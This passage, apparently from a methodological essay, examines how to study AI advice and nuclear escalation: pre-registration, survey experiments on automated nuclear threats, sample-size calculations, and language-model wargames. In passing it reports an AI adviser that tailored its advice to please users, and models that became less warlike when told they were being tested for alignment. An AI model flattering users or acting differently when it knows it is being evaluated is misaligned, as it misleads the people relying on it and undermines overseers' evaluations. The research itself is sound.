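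Rautenbach writes that people in wargames behave more like their real counterparts than people in surveys do. There is almost nothing to check this against for nuclear decisions, and Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that very little empirical work exists on what makes one wargame better than another. Reddie (2024) lists the difference between elite and non-elite players among the open questions. Researchers could study it by running the same game with officials and with students and comparing the treatment's effect in each group. They could make the same comparison between games with and without a live opponent.

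## Pre-registration, survey experiments and a worked design

Wargames produce so much data that researchers can nearly always find a difference somewhere. The menu in the International Crisis Wargame alone had sixteen actions. Suppose AI had no effect on players, and a researcher compared two groups on sixteen unrelated outcomes. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. The probability of finding at least one significant difference would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 per cent. If the researcher published only that result, readers could not tell that it was probably noise.

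### Deciding in advance

Pre-registration makes it harder for researchers to change their hypotheses or outcomes to fit the results. Before collecting any data, they post a dated public record of their hypotheses, outcomes, sample size and analysis. If they predicted more nuclear use and found only more alerts, they can't present alerts as the outcome they had planned to study. They also can't claim to have predicted that AI would make players more cautious if the record shows they expected it to make them bolder.

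People can fall into these habits without meaning to mislead anyone. In its two games on AI and deterrence, CSIS compared players who knew their rival's AI capabilities with players who didn't, and found no significant difference in the average force of their first responses. It then looked at how the choices spread across its six-point scale. Level-three responses made up 36 per cent of choices among players who knew and 60 per cent among those who didn't, and CSIS inferred that such knowledge could alter escalation. That may be right, but there are many ways to divide a six-point scale. To judge how much the pattern means, readers would need to know which comparison CSIS had planned.

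The record should also say when data collection will end. A wargame series can run for years, and its organisers see the results as they come in. If they test for a difference five times, at equal intervals through the series, and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5 to about 14 per cent. Researchers can still explore their data in ways they did not register, as long as they say so and treat any pattern they find as a hypothesis for the next study.

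A pre-registered prediction can be too vague to rule out much ("AI will affect escalation"), and often nobody compares the finished paper with the plan. A registered report deals with both problems by moving peer review before data collection. Reviewers read the question, design and analysis plan while they can still ask for a larger sample or a better control group. If the plan is good enough, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan.

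That commitment matters in this field because a finding that AI pushed players towards nuclear war is more exciting than a finding that it made no difference. If journals publish only the exciting findings, the published evidence will exaggerate the danger even when every individual study is honest. The main drawback is delay, since review can take months and a team that has access to a group of officers on one particular weekend may not be able to wait.

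### Threats that a computer would carry out

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) used pre-registered survey experiments to study automated nuclear threats. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents different versions of a short scenario and compare their answers. The journal published the paper as a research note, not a registered report.

Their argument starts from the old problem that a threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A computer takes no account of retaliation unless someone programs it to. A leader might therefore make the threat more believable by handing the launch decision to a machine, much as a driver in a game of chicken could throw the steering wheel out of the window.

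The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin keeps the final decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

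Schwartz and Horowitz measured the threat's credibility by asking how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line. They measured its effectiveness by asking how much respondents would support the UK crossing it anyway. They also asked about the risk of an accidental launch.

They ran the experiment three times. In September 2023 they surveyed 800 members of the UK public, and in February 2024 they surveyed about 1,060 more. The first survey included a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed it from the second because the sentence might have exaggerated the contrast. In October 2024 they put the softer wording to 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), each of whom read both versions in random order.

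| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 800 | Public, about 1,060 | MPs, 117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up, significant | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
| Support for crossing Russia's line | Down, significant | Down, not significant | Down about 9 points, significant |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up, significant | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

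In the first survey, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. But 42 to 47 per cent still supported crossing it, whichever version they read. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) later called the changes "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. They put the public's increase in belief at over 13 points and mention a sample of over 1,000, so the figure probably comes from the second survey.

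The result for MPs needs some care because their average support fell by only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The nine-point figure comes from reducing that scale to support or no support. The sample was also small. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. If Schwartz and Horowitz had split 117 MPs into two groups, they would have had 80 per cent power only for differences of about 25 points or more on a yes-or-no question.

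Showing every MP both versions helped, because comparing each person with themselves removes much of the noise. An earlier working paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), cites evidence that such designs cut the standard error, the usual measure of that noise, by 20 to 58 per cent. That would reduce the 25 points to somewhere between 11 and 20. An effect of nine points is therefore still at the limit of what the survey could detect, and statistically significant results at that limit tend to be overestimates. Respondents who see both versions may also guess what the researchers expect, although the same paper cites experiments in which this made little difference.

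These experiments bear mainly on claim (d), that governments will automate launch decisions or delegate them in advance. The usual motive given is fear of losing the command system. Schwartz and Horowitz add another, that an automated threat might win a crisis. But they surveyed the targets of the threat, so their results don't show whether a leader would accept the loss of control. They also told respondents that the system was real and switched on. An actual government would have to convince its rival of that, and Schwartz and Horowitz concede in their later article that verification would be extremely hard and that states would have reasons to bluff.

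Moreover, the immediate effect was to make people more willing to back down. This evidence suggests that if automation raises the risk of nuclear war, it does so by tempting governments to build systems that might launch by mistake. The surveys measured how likely respondents thought such a mistake was, which is weak evidence of how often one would happen.

### What the failed predictions tell readers

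The published paper by Schwartz and Horowitz lists six registered hypotheses about automated threats. The first survey found no significant effect for three of them: that automation would make Russia seem more threatening, increase support for military spending and reduce support for nuclear disarmament.

If they had not registered these hypotheses, they could have left out the three questions, and the paper would have looked tidier but lost its most uncomfortable finding. Backlash was supposed to be a disadvantage of automating, since a country that frightens its rivals into rearming gains less than it hoped. The first survey suggests that a leader who is already making an explicit nuclear threat may face little extra public hostility for automating it.

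Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that attitudes had no room to move because respondents already saw Russia as very threatening and few wanted to disarm. The working paper supports this to some extent. It has eleven hypotheses because it also compares both explicit threats with a vaguer warning from Putin that does not mention nuclear weapons. The published paper reports that comparison only in its appendix. Compared with the vague warning, an explicit threat made Russia seem more threatening, increased support for military spending and reduced support for disarmament. So the questions could detect a change in attitudes, and the explicit threat may have moved attitudes most of the way they could go. Still, Schwartz and Horowitz thought of this explanation after seeing the data. A new survey could test it with a question whose answers start nearer the middle of the scale, such as how much extra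 tax people would pay for defence.

Whether Putin's threat was explicit or vague had a more consistent effect than whether a person or an automated system would carry it out. In the first survey, 56 per cent of respondents thought Russia would probably use nuclear weapons after an explicit threat, against 35 per cent after the vague warning. Explicit threats were also more credible and more effective than vague ones among MPs.

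The MPs' answers cast more doubt on the theory than on the main result. The theory is that people back down because automation makes a threat more believable. MPs were more willing to back down when the threat was automated, but they found it no more believable, putting the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases. If the effect is real, it must have another cause. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two possibilities. MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, and preferred not to gamble. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down.

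Both ideas are plausible, and a follow-up survey could distinguish between them by asking MPs how confident they are in their estimates and how they would defend a retreat in public. Without the registered prediction about credibility, the researchers could easily have presented either idea as their original theory.

### Why wargames are harder to register

Wargames are harder to pre-register than surveys. Survey respondents tick boxes, and researchers can specify in advance how they will count the answers. In a wargame, a team may write half a page of prose that researchers must interpret, an umpire may have to decide whether the team's blockade works, and the organisers may rewrite the briefing after a bad first session. The people making these unregistered decisions may be hoping for a particular result.

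A sentence in a written plan such as "prepare all options, including strategic ones" might or might not count as a nuclear alert, so the registration should include a codebook that defines each outcome and gives examples of borderline cases. Two coders should then apply it separately without knowing which group wrote each plan. Before they start, someone who takes no part in the coding must remove phrases that reveal the group, such as "the AI's recommendation".

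The researchers also have to register how much agreement between coders they will require. Simple percentages are misleading when an outcome is rare. Suppose two coders each find nuclear use in 9 per cent of plans and agree about 90 per cent of the plans. That sounds reliable, but two coders who scattered those labels at random would agree 83.6 per cent of the time (0.91² + 0.09²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance:

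κ = (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) discarded any measure that scored below 0.60, which removed five items from their codebook. They used an AI model to code all their chat transcripts and had a research assistant independently code a tenth of them as a check. Wargame researchers could do the same, but they should register the exact model and instructions, since a newer model might code the same plan differently.

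An umpire's rulings change what happens next, so an umpire who expects AI to be dangerous might, without noticing, give the AI-advised teams a more hostile rival. The usual remedy is to write the rulings beforehand, in a table that gives the rival's response to every action on the menu. Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game* catalogues a series of games from 2021 to 2023 that used this kind of fixed adjudication over two moves. When players do something the table does not cover, an umpire who does not know the team's group can choose the nearest listed action and log the choice. The researchers can later check whether the results depend on those cases.

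Changes to the scenario are probably the hardest to avoid. Players may misread a map, or a real war may break out that resembles the invented one. Banning all changes would leave researchers with a faulty game, so it makes more sense to register a fixed list of permitted changes. These might include correcting spelling, clarifying a rule without changing it, translating the briefing and updating dates. Any change to the military balance, the menu, the time limit or the advice would start a new version of the game, with teams again assigned at random to every group. The analysis would then compare teams only with others that played the same version. A few pilot games, whose results do not count, should reveal most of the faults before the main games begin.

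Researchers who change several things at once may be unable to explain their results. War on the Rocks published an account of language models playing games in which the outcome differed from an earlier study's. The researchers had dropped the specified goals and replaced the menu with free-form moves, and they say they do not know which change mattered. Schwartz and Horowitz did better when they decided that their wording was too strong, because they ran the softer version as a separate study with new respondents and reported both studies.

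### A three-arm test of AI advice

None of the wargames described so far tested claim (a), that AI advice makes decision-makers more willing to escalate. Researchers have attempted the comparison needed to test it in two recent experiments, though neither involved a nuclear crisis.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a target identification task. The cadets made a first judgement, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were better at judging when to trust the algorithm than 702 similar members of the public in nine countries. Military training may explain this, but the cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it. Identifying a target is also very different from deciding whether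 to escalate, because it has a right answer.

In a pre-registered experiment with 572 participants, including the human advisers, Maier and colleagues asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. People answered after a live chat with an AI system, a chat with another person, or no advice. They rated the AI as considerably more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none, and the differences were not significant. Trust in an adviser is evidently a poor substitute for measuring what people do, so a study of claim (a) that only asked officers whether they trusted AI could easily get the wrong answer.

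The wargame would use the same three groups, or arms. Its players would be teams of five people with crisis-staff experience, leading an invented nuclear-armed state against a scripted rival. Halfway through, every team receives a page with the same facts about the rival's latest movements. Teams in the no-advice arm receive only these facts. In the other two arms, the page also recommends putting nuclear forces on alert and preparing to strike the rival's air bases. The recommendation is worded identically in both, but one version attributes it to the human crisis staff and the other to an AI decision-support system. If only the advised teams received the facts, the researchers could not separate the effect of the advice from the effect of being better informed.

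A live chat with the adviser would be more realistic, but participants would no longer all receive the same advice. In the donation experiment, the AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the human advisers 64.5. By one measure, 87 per cent of the AI advisers affirmed what the person was doing, compared with 47 per cent of the human ones. The AI also changed its position to suit the user. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all twenty attempts, yet in conversation it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. An AI system in a live wargame might likewise encourage a hawkish team to escalate and a cautious team to hold back. This should be tested in a separate experiment, after the simpler one has shown whether the source of the advice matters.

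Players also have to believe the label. Although Maier and colleagues promised participants that the study involved no deception, only 64 per cent of those who chatted with a person believed it was a person. A written memo may raise fewer suspicions, but researchers should still ask every player after the game who they thought had produced it. The main analysis should keep each team in its assigned arm whatever its players answer, because dropping the sceptics would leave groups that no longer differ only by chance. To avoid lying to players, researchers could have an AI system draft the memo and experienced staff officers then review and sign it, so that both labels are accurate.

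The recommendation should contain one mistake that a careful team could catch, such as treating a routine exercise listed in the briefing book as a mobilisation. Claim (a) rests mainly on automation bias, so if it is right, teams with AI advice should miss the mistake more often. If they escalate more but check just as carefully, something other than automation bias explains the escalation. Both advisers also need the same stated record of accuracy, because a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system has been consistently accurate than when its performance has varied.

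The main outcome would be whether the team puts its nuclear forces on alert, since alerts are common enough in games to compare. Alerts are an imperfect measure because a team may raise one out of caution. The researchers should therefore also register nuclear use and the most forceful action chosen as secondary outcomes.

Researchers also have to decide which comparison settles the claim. Leaders already have human advisers, so it is more useful to test whether AI advice leads to more alerts than the same advice from staff. The no-advice arm helps explain the result.

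| Alert rates | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| AI advice above human advice | Supports claim (a) |
| AI and human advice equal, both above no advice | Escalatory advice is dangerous, but the machine adds nothing; counts against claim (a) |
| All three equal | Teams ignored the advice; counts against claim (a) |
| AI advice below human advice | Teams distrusted the machine; counts against claim (a) |

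The second row is a real possibility. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI.

The researchers need to define "equal", because two groups of teams will almost never produce identical rates. One reasonable rule is that the claim fails, for these players and this scenario, if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely below an increase of 20 percentage points. The interval is the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data. If it includes both zero and 20, the researchers should report the result as inconclusive.

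All the advice in this game is escalatory, so the game can't show whether AI also makes restraint more persuasive. Distrusting a machine can also be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after, according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. Adding two arms, one in which staff recommend restraint and one in which an AI system does, would test the effect of such advice. If AI advice reduced escalation when it recommended restraint as much as it increased escalation when it recommended force, claim (a) would hold only for systems that recommend force, and how the software was designed would matter more than whether teams had it.

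### How many teams it would take

For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of teams needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates the researchers want to tell apart. The value 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which can detect a difference in either direction, and 0.84 comes from 80 per cent power. Together they contribute a factor of about 7.85. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of teams needed.

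The International Crisis Wargame provides realistic starting rates: 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons in its second scenario, and 33 per cent went on alert in its first. Detecting a doubling of nuclear use from 9 to 18 per cent requires 7.85 × (0.0819 + 0.1476) / 0.0081, or about 222 teams per arm. Detecting a rise in alerts from 33 to 53 per cent requires 7.85 × (0.2211 + 0.2491) / 0.04, or about 92 teams per arm. The table rounds these results up to whole teams and adds a smaller rise in alerts, of the size that Schwartz and Horowitz found among MPs.

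| Change to detect | Teams per arm | Teams in three arms | Players, at five per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use, 9% to 18% | 223 | 669 | 3,345 |
| Alerts, 33% to 53% | 93 | 279 | 1,395 |
| Alerts, 33% to 42% | 451 | 1,353 | 6,765 |

The International Crisis Wargame series had 580 players in 115 teams. With roughly 29 teams per group, it could reliably detect only a rise of about 35 percentage points or more from an alert rate of 33 per cent. A three-arm game with alerts as its main outcome would need well over twice as many players, which is ambitious but conceivable. One with nuclear use as its main outcome would need almost six times as many.

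Even 93 teams per arm would leave a fair amount of doubt about the size of any effect. If a third of the teams in each advised arm went on alert, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about 14 points below zero to 14 points above. That rules out a 20-point increase, so the claim would fail under the registered rule, but AI advice might still raise alerts by 10 points. Excluding a 10-point increase with the same power would take about 347 teams per arm. These sample sizes are also for a single main comparison. If the researchers wanted any of the three possible comparisons between arms to count as a main finding, they would need a stricter test for each, which would raise the original requirement to about 123 teams per arm.

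By the same formula, a study with 29 people in two groups, as in the CSIS games, has 80 per cent power only for differences of about 46 points or more, for example between 27 and 73 per cent. It would miss a real difference of 20 points, between 40 and 60 per cent, about four times out of five. The formula is rough for groups this small, and an exact test would generally need an even larger difference.

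Researchers can learn more from each team by asking players, before the advice arrives, to write down privately what they would do. Maier and colleagues did this with donations, and people's first answers strongly predicted their final ones. Adjusting for such answers removes much of the variation unrelated to the advice. However, people may stick to what they wrote, which would make any adviser look less influential.

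All these calculations count teams, because members of a team influence one another. If researchers survey each player separately after the discussion, five answers from one team contain less information than five from strangers. The effective sample is

effective sample = number of players / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the size of the team and ρ measures how alike teammates' answers are, from 0 (no more than strangers') to 1 (identical). An arm of 460 players in 92 teams is worth 460 independent people if ρ is 0, about 209 if it is 0.3, and only 92 if it is 1. Researchers who treat the 460 as independent will report far more certainty than they have. If the CSIS players sat in four rooms of about seven, even a ρ of 0.1 would reduce the 29 to about 18, and the smallest difference the games could reliably detect would grow from 46 points to about 55.

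Teams that play on the same day in the same place can also resemble one another, because they share a facilitator and often an employer. In the first scenario of the International Crisis Wargame, none of the seven teams at Tufts University went on nuclear alert, but seven of the twelve in Argentina did. If the organisers gave AI advice to everyone in one place and human advice to everyone in another, they could mistake a difference between naval officers and graduate students for an effect of AI. With ten teams per session and a ρ of only 0.05 between them, assigning whole sessions to one arm would also raise the number of teams needed per arm from 92 to about 134. The organisers can easily avoid both problems by running all three arms in every session.

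## Games played by language models

Researchers can get around the shortage of human players by using a language model instead, which is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. They give the model the briefing and ask it to choose the next move. They can then run hundreds of games in a few hours.

These games measure how a particular model behaves as a player or adviser. Rautenbach expects people to mostly keep the final say on nuclear use. In that case, a model's behaviour is relevant to claim (a), about AI advice, only if leaders follow the advice.

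Suppose a model recommends force 30 percentage points more often than staff officers would. If leaders consult it on half of their decisions and, when it disagrees with the staff, follow it instead of them a fifth of the time, forceful decisions become only 3 points more common (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2). A game without people can't measure how often leaders consult the model or follow it. Measuring the 30-point difference also requires staff officers to answer the same questions as the model.

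### Payne's tournament

The method goes back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which put models in charge of invented nations. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief on the study, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), all five models escalated, some to the point of using nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was the one that had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the answers those people prefer.

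The best-known later study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne ran a tournament of 21 two-player games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

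The models chose from thirty actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Eight were concessions and ten involved nuclear weapons. Payne gave each action a score from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. By his count, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 out of 21. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went further in forty turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model chose any of the eight concessions.

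The share of games in which a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon may be lower than 95 per cent. Payne counts any action scoring 450 or more as crossing the threshold of tactical use, but two of the actions above that line are only threats to attack cities. The game also had an accident rule that gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the menu. An accident could therefore turn the forward deployment of tactical weapons into a nuclear strike, and 86 per cent of games had at least one accident. Payne has released the code and results, so other researchers could redo the count.

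The players' goals matter as much as the actions available to them. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores, and a large enough lead won the game. Heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths carried no penalty. The scenarios also encouraged force. In one, allies would defect from a leader who backed down. In another, according to the briefing, success "requires decisive nuclear action" before the enemy was ready. Conceding meant losing territory, which makes it less surprising that no model made concessions.

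### Three explanations for the escalation

The simplest explanation is that the models themselves are inclined to escalate. Payne's best evidence is that they behaved differently under the same rules. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities within sixteen turns, while GPT-5.2 playing itself kept escalation low for forty. Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline could overcome. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in only one of its six open-ended games but in all eight of its games with a deadline.

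The split is so sharp that chance is unlikely to explain it, but Payne did not vary the deadline separately from the story. The deadline scenarios included the one that called for nuclear action and another in which defeat meant the end of the regime. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the deadline, the story or both. Payne also acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove that GPT-5.2's training caused the restraint.

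In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) emphasize the texts that models learn from. The classics of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private meetings that the training data doesn't cover. A model trained on the public record would therefore have a distorted picture of how leaders think.

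Panda and Reddie credit Payne with the idea that training on human feedback makes models escalate, but his paper argues nearly the reverse. The Stanford brief also fits their own explanation better than the one they credit to Payne. If the model without feedback training was the most aggressive, the aggression probably came from the texts the models learned from, and the later training reduced it. However, this comparison relies on one old model, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

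The third explanation is the design of the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describe three versions of a crisis between Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own aims and described their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models still avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

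The weapons made little difference and the goal seemed to make a great deal, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Suppose they ran two of the versions three times each, and all three games with the given goal went nuclear while none of the others did. Even if the goal had no effect, randomly shuffling those six results would produce a split this clean, in either direction, one time in ten. A comparison with Payne's games can't separate the effect of the goals from that of the format, because both differed.

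### Separating the goals from the menu

League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate the two. It would use one scenario and one fixed version of one model, and vary two things: whether the game gives the players a goal or lets them choose one, and whether they pick moves from a menu or write their own. This is a two-by-two design, with four groups covering every combination. League and Dawson estimate that it would take a few hundred runs. With 400, it could look like this:

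| | Menu of moves | Free-form moves |
|---|---|---|
| Goal given | 100 games, closest to Payne's | 100 games, closest to League and Dawson's last version |
| Goal self-chosen | 100 games, tried in neither study | 100 games, closest to League and Dawson's first two versions |

The main outcome would be the share of games in which a player deliberately uses a nuclear weapon, excluding threats and accidents. Different results would point to different explanations.

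| Nuclear use | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| High with a given goal, low with a self-chosen one, in both formats | The goals of the game |
| High with a menu, low with free-form moves, whatever the goal | The format |
| High only when a given goal and a menu occur together | Goals and format in combination |
| High in all four groups | The model or its training texts |
| Low in all four groups | Something else in Payne's games, such as the scoring, the deadlines or the particular models |

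Every game provides data on both questions, so the researchers would compare 200 games with 200 to measure the effect of goals, and again to measure the effect of format. If nuclear weapons are used in around 50 per cent of games, each comparison would have 80 per cent power to detect a difference of about 14 percentage points. Showing that goals matter more with a menu than without one would be harder, because the effect of goals would have to differ between the two formats by about 28 points to be detected with the same power.

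Free-form moves need the same codebook and blind coders as the written plans of human teams. Scoring has to be identical in all four groups, because a rule that rewards the more forceful player effectively gives players a goal. The wording of an assigned goal also matters. "Resolve the dispute on your terms" encourages force more than "keep your population alive" does, so a careful team would try several goals. It should also record the goals that models choose for themselves. If a model given no goal usually decides to avoid war, that result reflects the model as well as the game.

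Researchers would need to avoid telling the model what they are testing. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found that all 20 models it examined became less willing to start a war when the prompt said it was a test of alignment, or whether a model's behaviour fits human values. This does not prove that the models were faking, but a team that used such a phrase in only one group would ruin the comparison. The study recommends treating disclosure of the test's purpose as another factor to vary.

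Even high nuclear use in all four groups would not show whether the cause was the model or its training texts. To test the effect of the texts, researchers could take a model with public weights and train one copy further on histories of negotiated settlements, another on deterrence theory and a third on unrelated material of the same length. If the copies then played the same games differently, the texts would be at least part of the cause.

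### Precision without accuracy

Running a model thousands of times is cheap, but the runs shouldn't be counted as thousands of separate pieces of evidence, because they can all share the same bias. League and Dawson compare such repetition to weighing a steak many times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives readings that agree closely but are all too high.

The expected squared error of an average is

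bias² + variance / n

where n is the number of runs. More runs shrink the second term but leave the bias alone. Say a model uses nuclear weapons in 60 per cent of games, and the rate the researchers really want to know, perhaps for other models or for human officials, is 30 per cent. With 1,000 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends from 57 to 63 per cent. With 10,000 it narrows to between 59 and 61. The estimate is still 30 points out, and the narrower interval makes the wrong answer look more certain.

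Using several models helps only if their biases differ. Most were trained on much of the same public text, so they may share many errors. By the formula for teammates in the previous section, eight models whose biases have a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two independent ones. League and Dawson would test several models after the single-model study to see whether its results generalise. They would prefer models stored on their own machines, because a company can change a hosted model halfway through a study. This would exclude the most advanced commercial models, which may be the ones that governments use.

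### How easily the answers change

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on multiple versions of each scenario to avoid relying on one model or one phrasing. Experts wrote the 151 scenarios, of which 76 are about escalation and the rest are about acquiring, preventing or limiting nuclear weapons. The versions differed in which country the model was advising, and some added a sentence about a threat to national survival together with one raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. Each model answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses in total.

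In the escalation scenarios, models could choose no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The two nuclear options together made up between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of each model's answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of every model's answers, and Claude never chose it.

| What changed | Effect in the escalation scenarios |
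|---|---|
| Nothing; the same prompt five times, with the options reordered | All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of prompts |
| The country advised | Nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 10 per cent for the United States |
| Sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike | Significant rise for three of eight models, at most 8 points |

On 24 per cent of the escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this most often, and 78 per cent of its nuclear answers were to prompts that it also gave non-nuclear answers to. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) had already found that models are inconsistent when they write their own answers. An officer who asked such a system only once could not tell that asking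 again might produce the opposite advice. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, however, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

The country effect is harder to judge. Some of it may reflect real doctrine. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences bias because they have no neutral standard to measure against. They also have no human answers to the same scenarios, so the benchmark can't show whether any model is more escalatory than the staff it might advise, the comparison needed to test claim (a).

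The language of the prompt can matter even more than the country. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a ten-round contest over a fictional resource. Each model advised Alpha, which had nuclear weapons, against Beta, which had none and could not retaliate. Launching always guaranteed victory, and the prompt contained nothing about civilians or morality. In the most revealing scenario, Alpha was certain to win even without launching.

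Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of those games in English and in none in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent in English and 13 per cent in Japanese. Across the whole study, the other two Claude models also launched less often in Japanese, but five models launched in most games whatever the language. Other languages do not reliably reduce launches either, since Gemini Pro launched in every game in French and Portuguese.

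Touchent then ran his own two-by-two experiment with Sonnet, varying the language of the prompt separately from the language the model had to reason in. Each group had thirty games.

| | Reasons in English | Reasons in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of reasoning clearly had the larger effect. This supports Panda and Reddie to some extent, since English and Japanese writing about nuclear weapons differ greatly and a model reasoning in Japanese may draw on different associations. But Touchent could not inspect the training texts, and a Claude model had translated the prompts. The table also shows that people designing such games can change the results by adding an instruction that looks harmless. Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of the English games when it had no instruction about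 the language of reasoning, and in 93 per cent when it was told to reason in English.

Together, the studies favour League and Dawson's explanation more than any one of them does alone. All three 2026 studies included GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's games in every language and scenario, but chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. DeepSeek V3.2, which was in two of the studies, showed much the same contrast. In Touchent's prompt, the leadership expected the adviser to win and retaliation was ruled out, while the benchmark had no score to maximise. Both used a fixed set of options, so a menu alone does not seem enough to make a model launch.

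Payne's figures are harder to compare because he counted games rather than single decisions. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would have a 33 per cent chance of doing so at least once in twenty turns. The three studies also differed in many ways besides their goals, so the randomised version is still worth running.

### Whether the games say anything about people

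Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat these games as wargames. They argue that wargames are for studying human judgement, and that their players bring professional habits, private beliefs and attitudes to risk that a model does not have. Games between models provide data about models, which can help developers change how a model behaves but reveal little about a crisis that people control.

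Payne is more hopeful, arguing that researchers could have models play thousands of games to test ideas about deterrence that would be too expensive to test on people, provided they first establish where the models' reasoning matches human reasoning and where it does not. As evidence of a match, he points out that the models' statements about credibility, reputation and closing windows of opportunity were much like those of strategists.

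I find this evidence weak. The models were trained on the strategists' work, so their use of the same concepts does not show that the theories describe real leaders. Some of the language may also have come from the game. In the relevant scenarios, models reasoned that the opportunity might not come again. Payne counts this as support for power transition theory, which holds that states take risks when the balance of power is shifting. But Claude's explanation of one of these decisions cited the scenario as the source of that idea.

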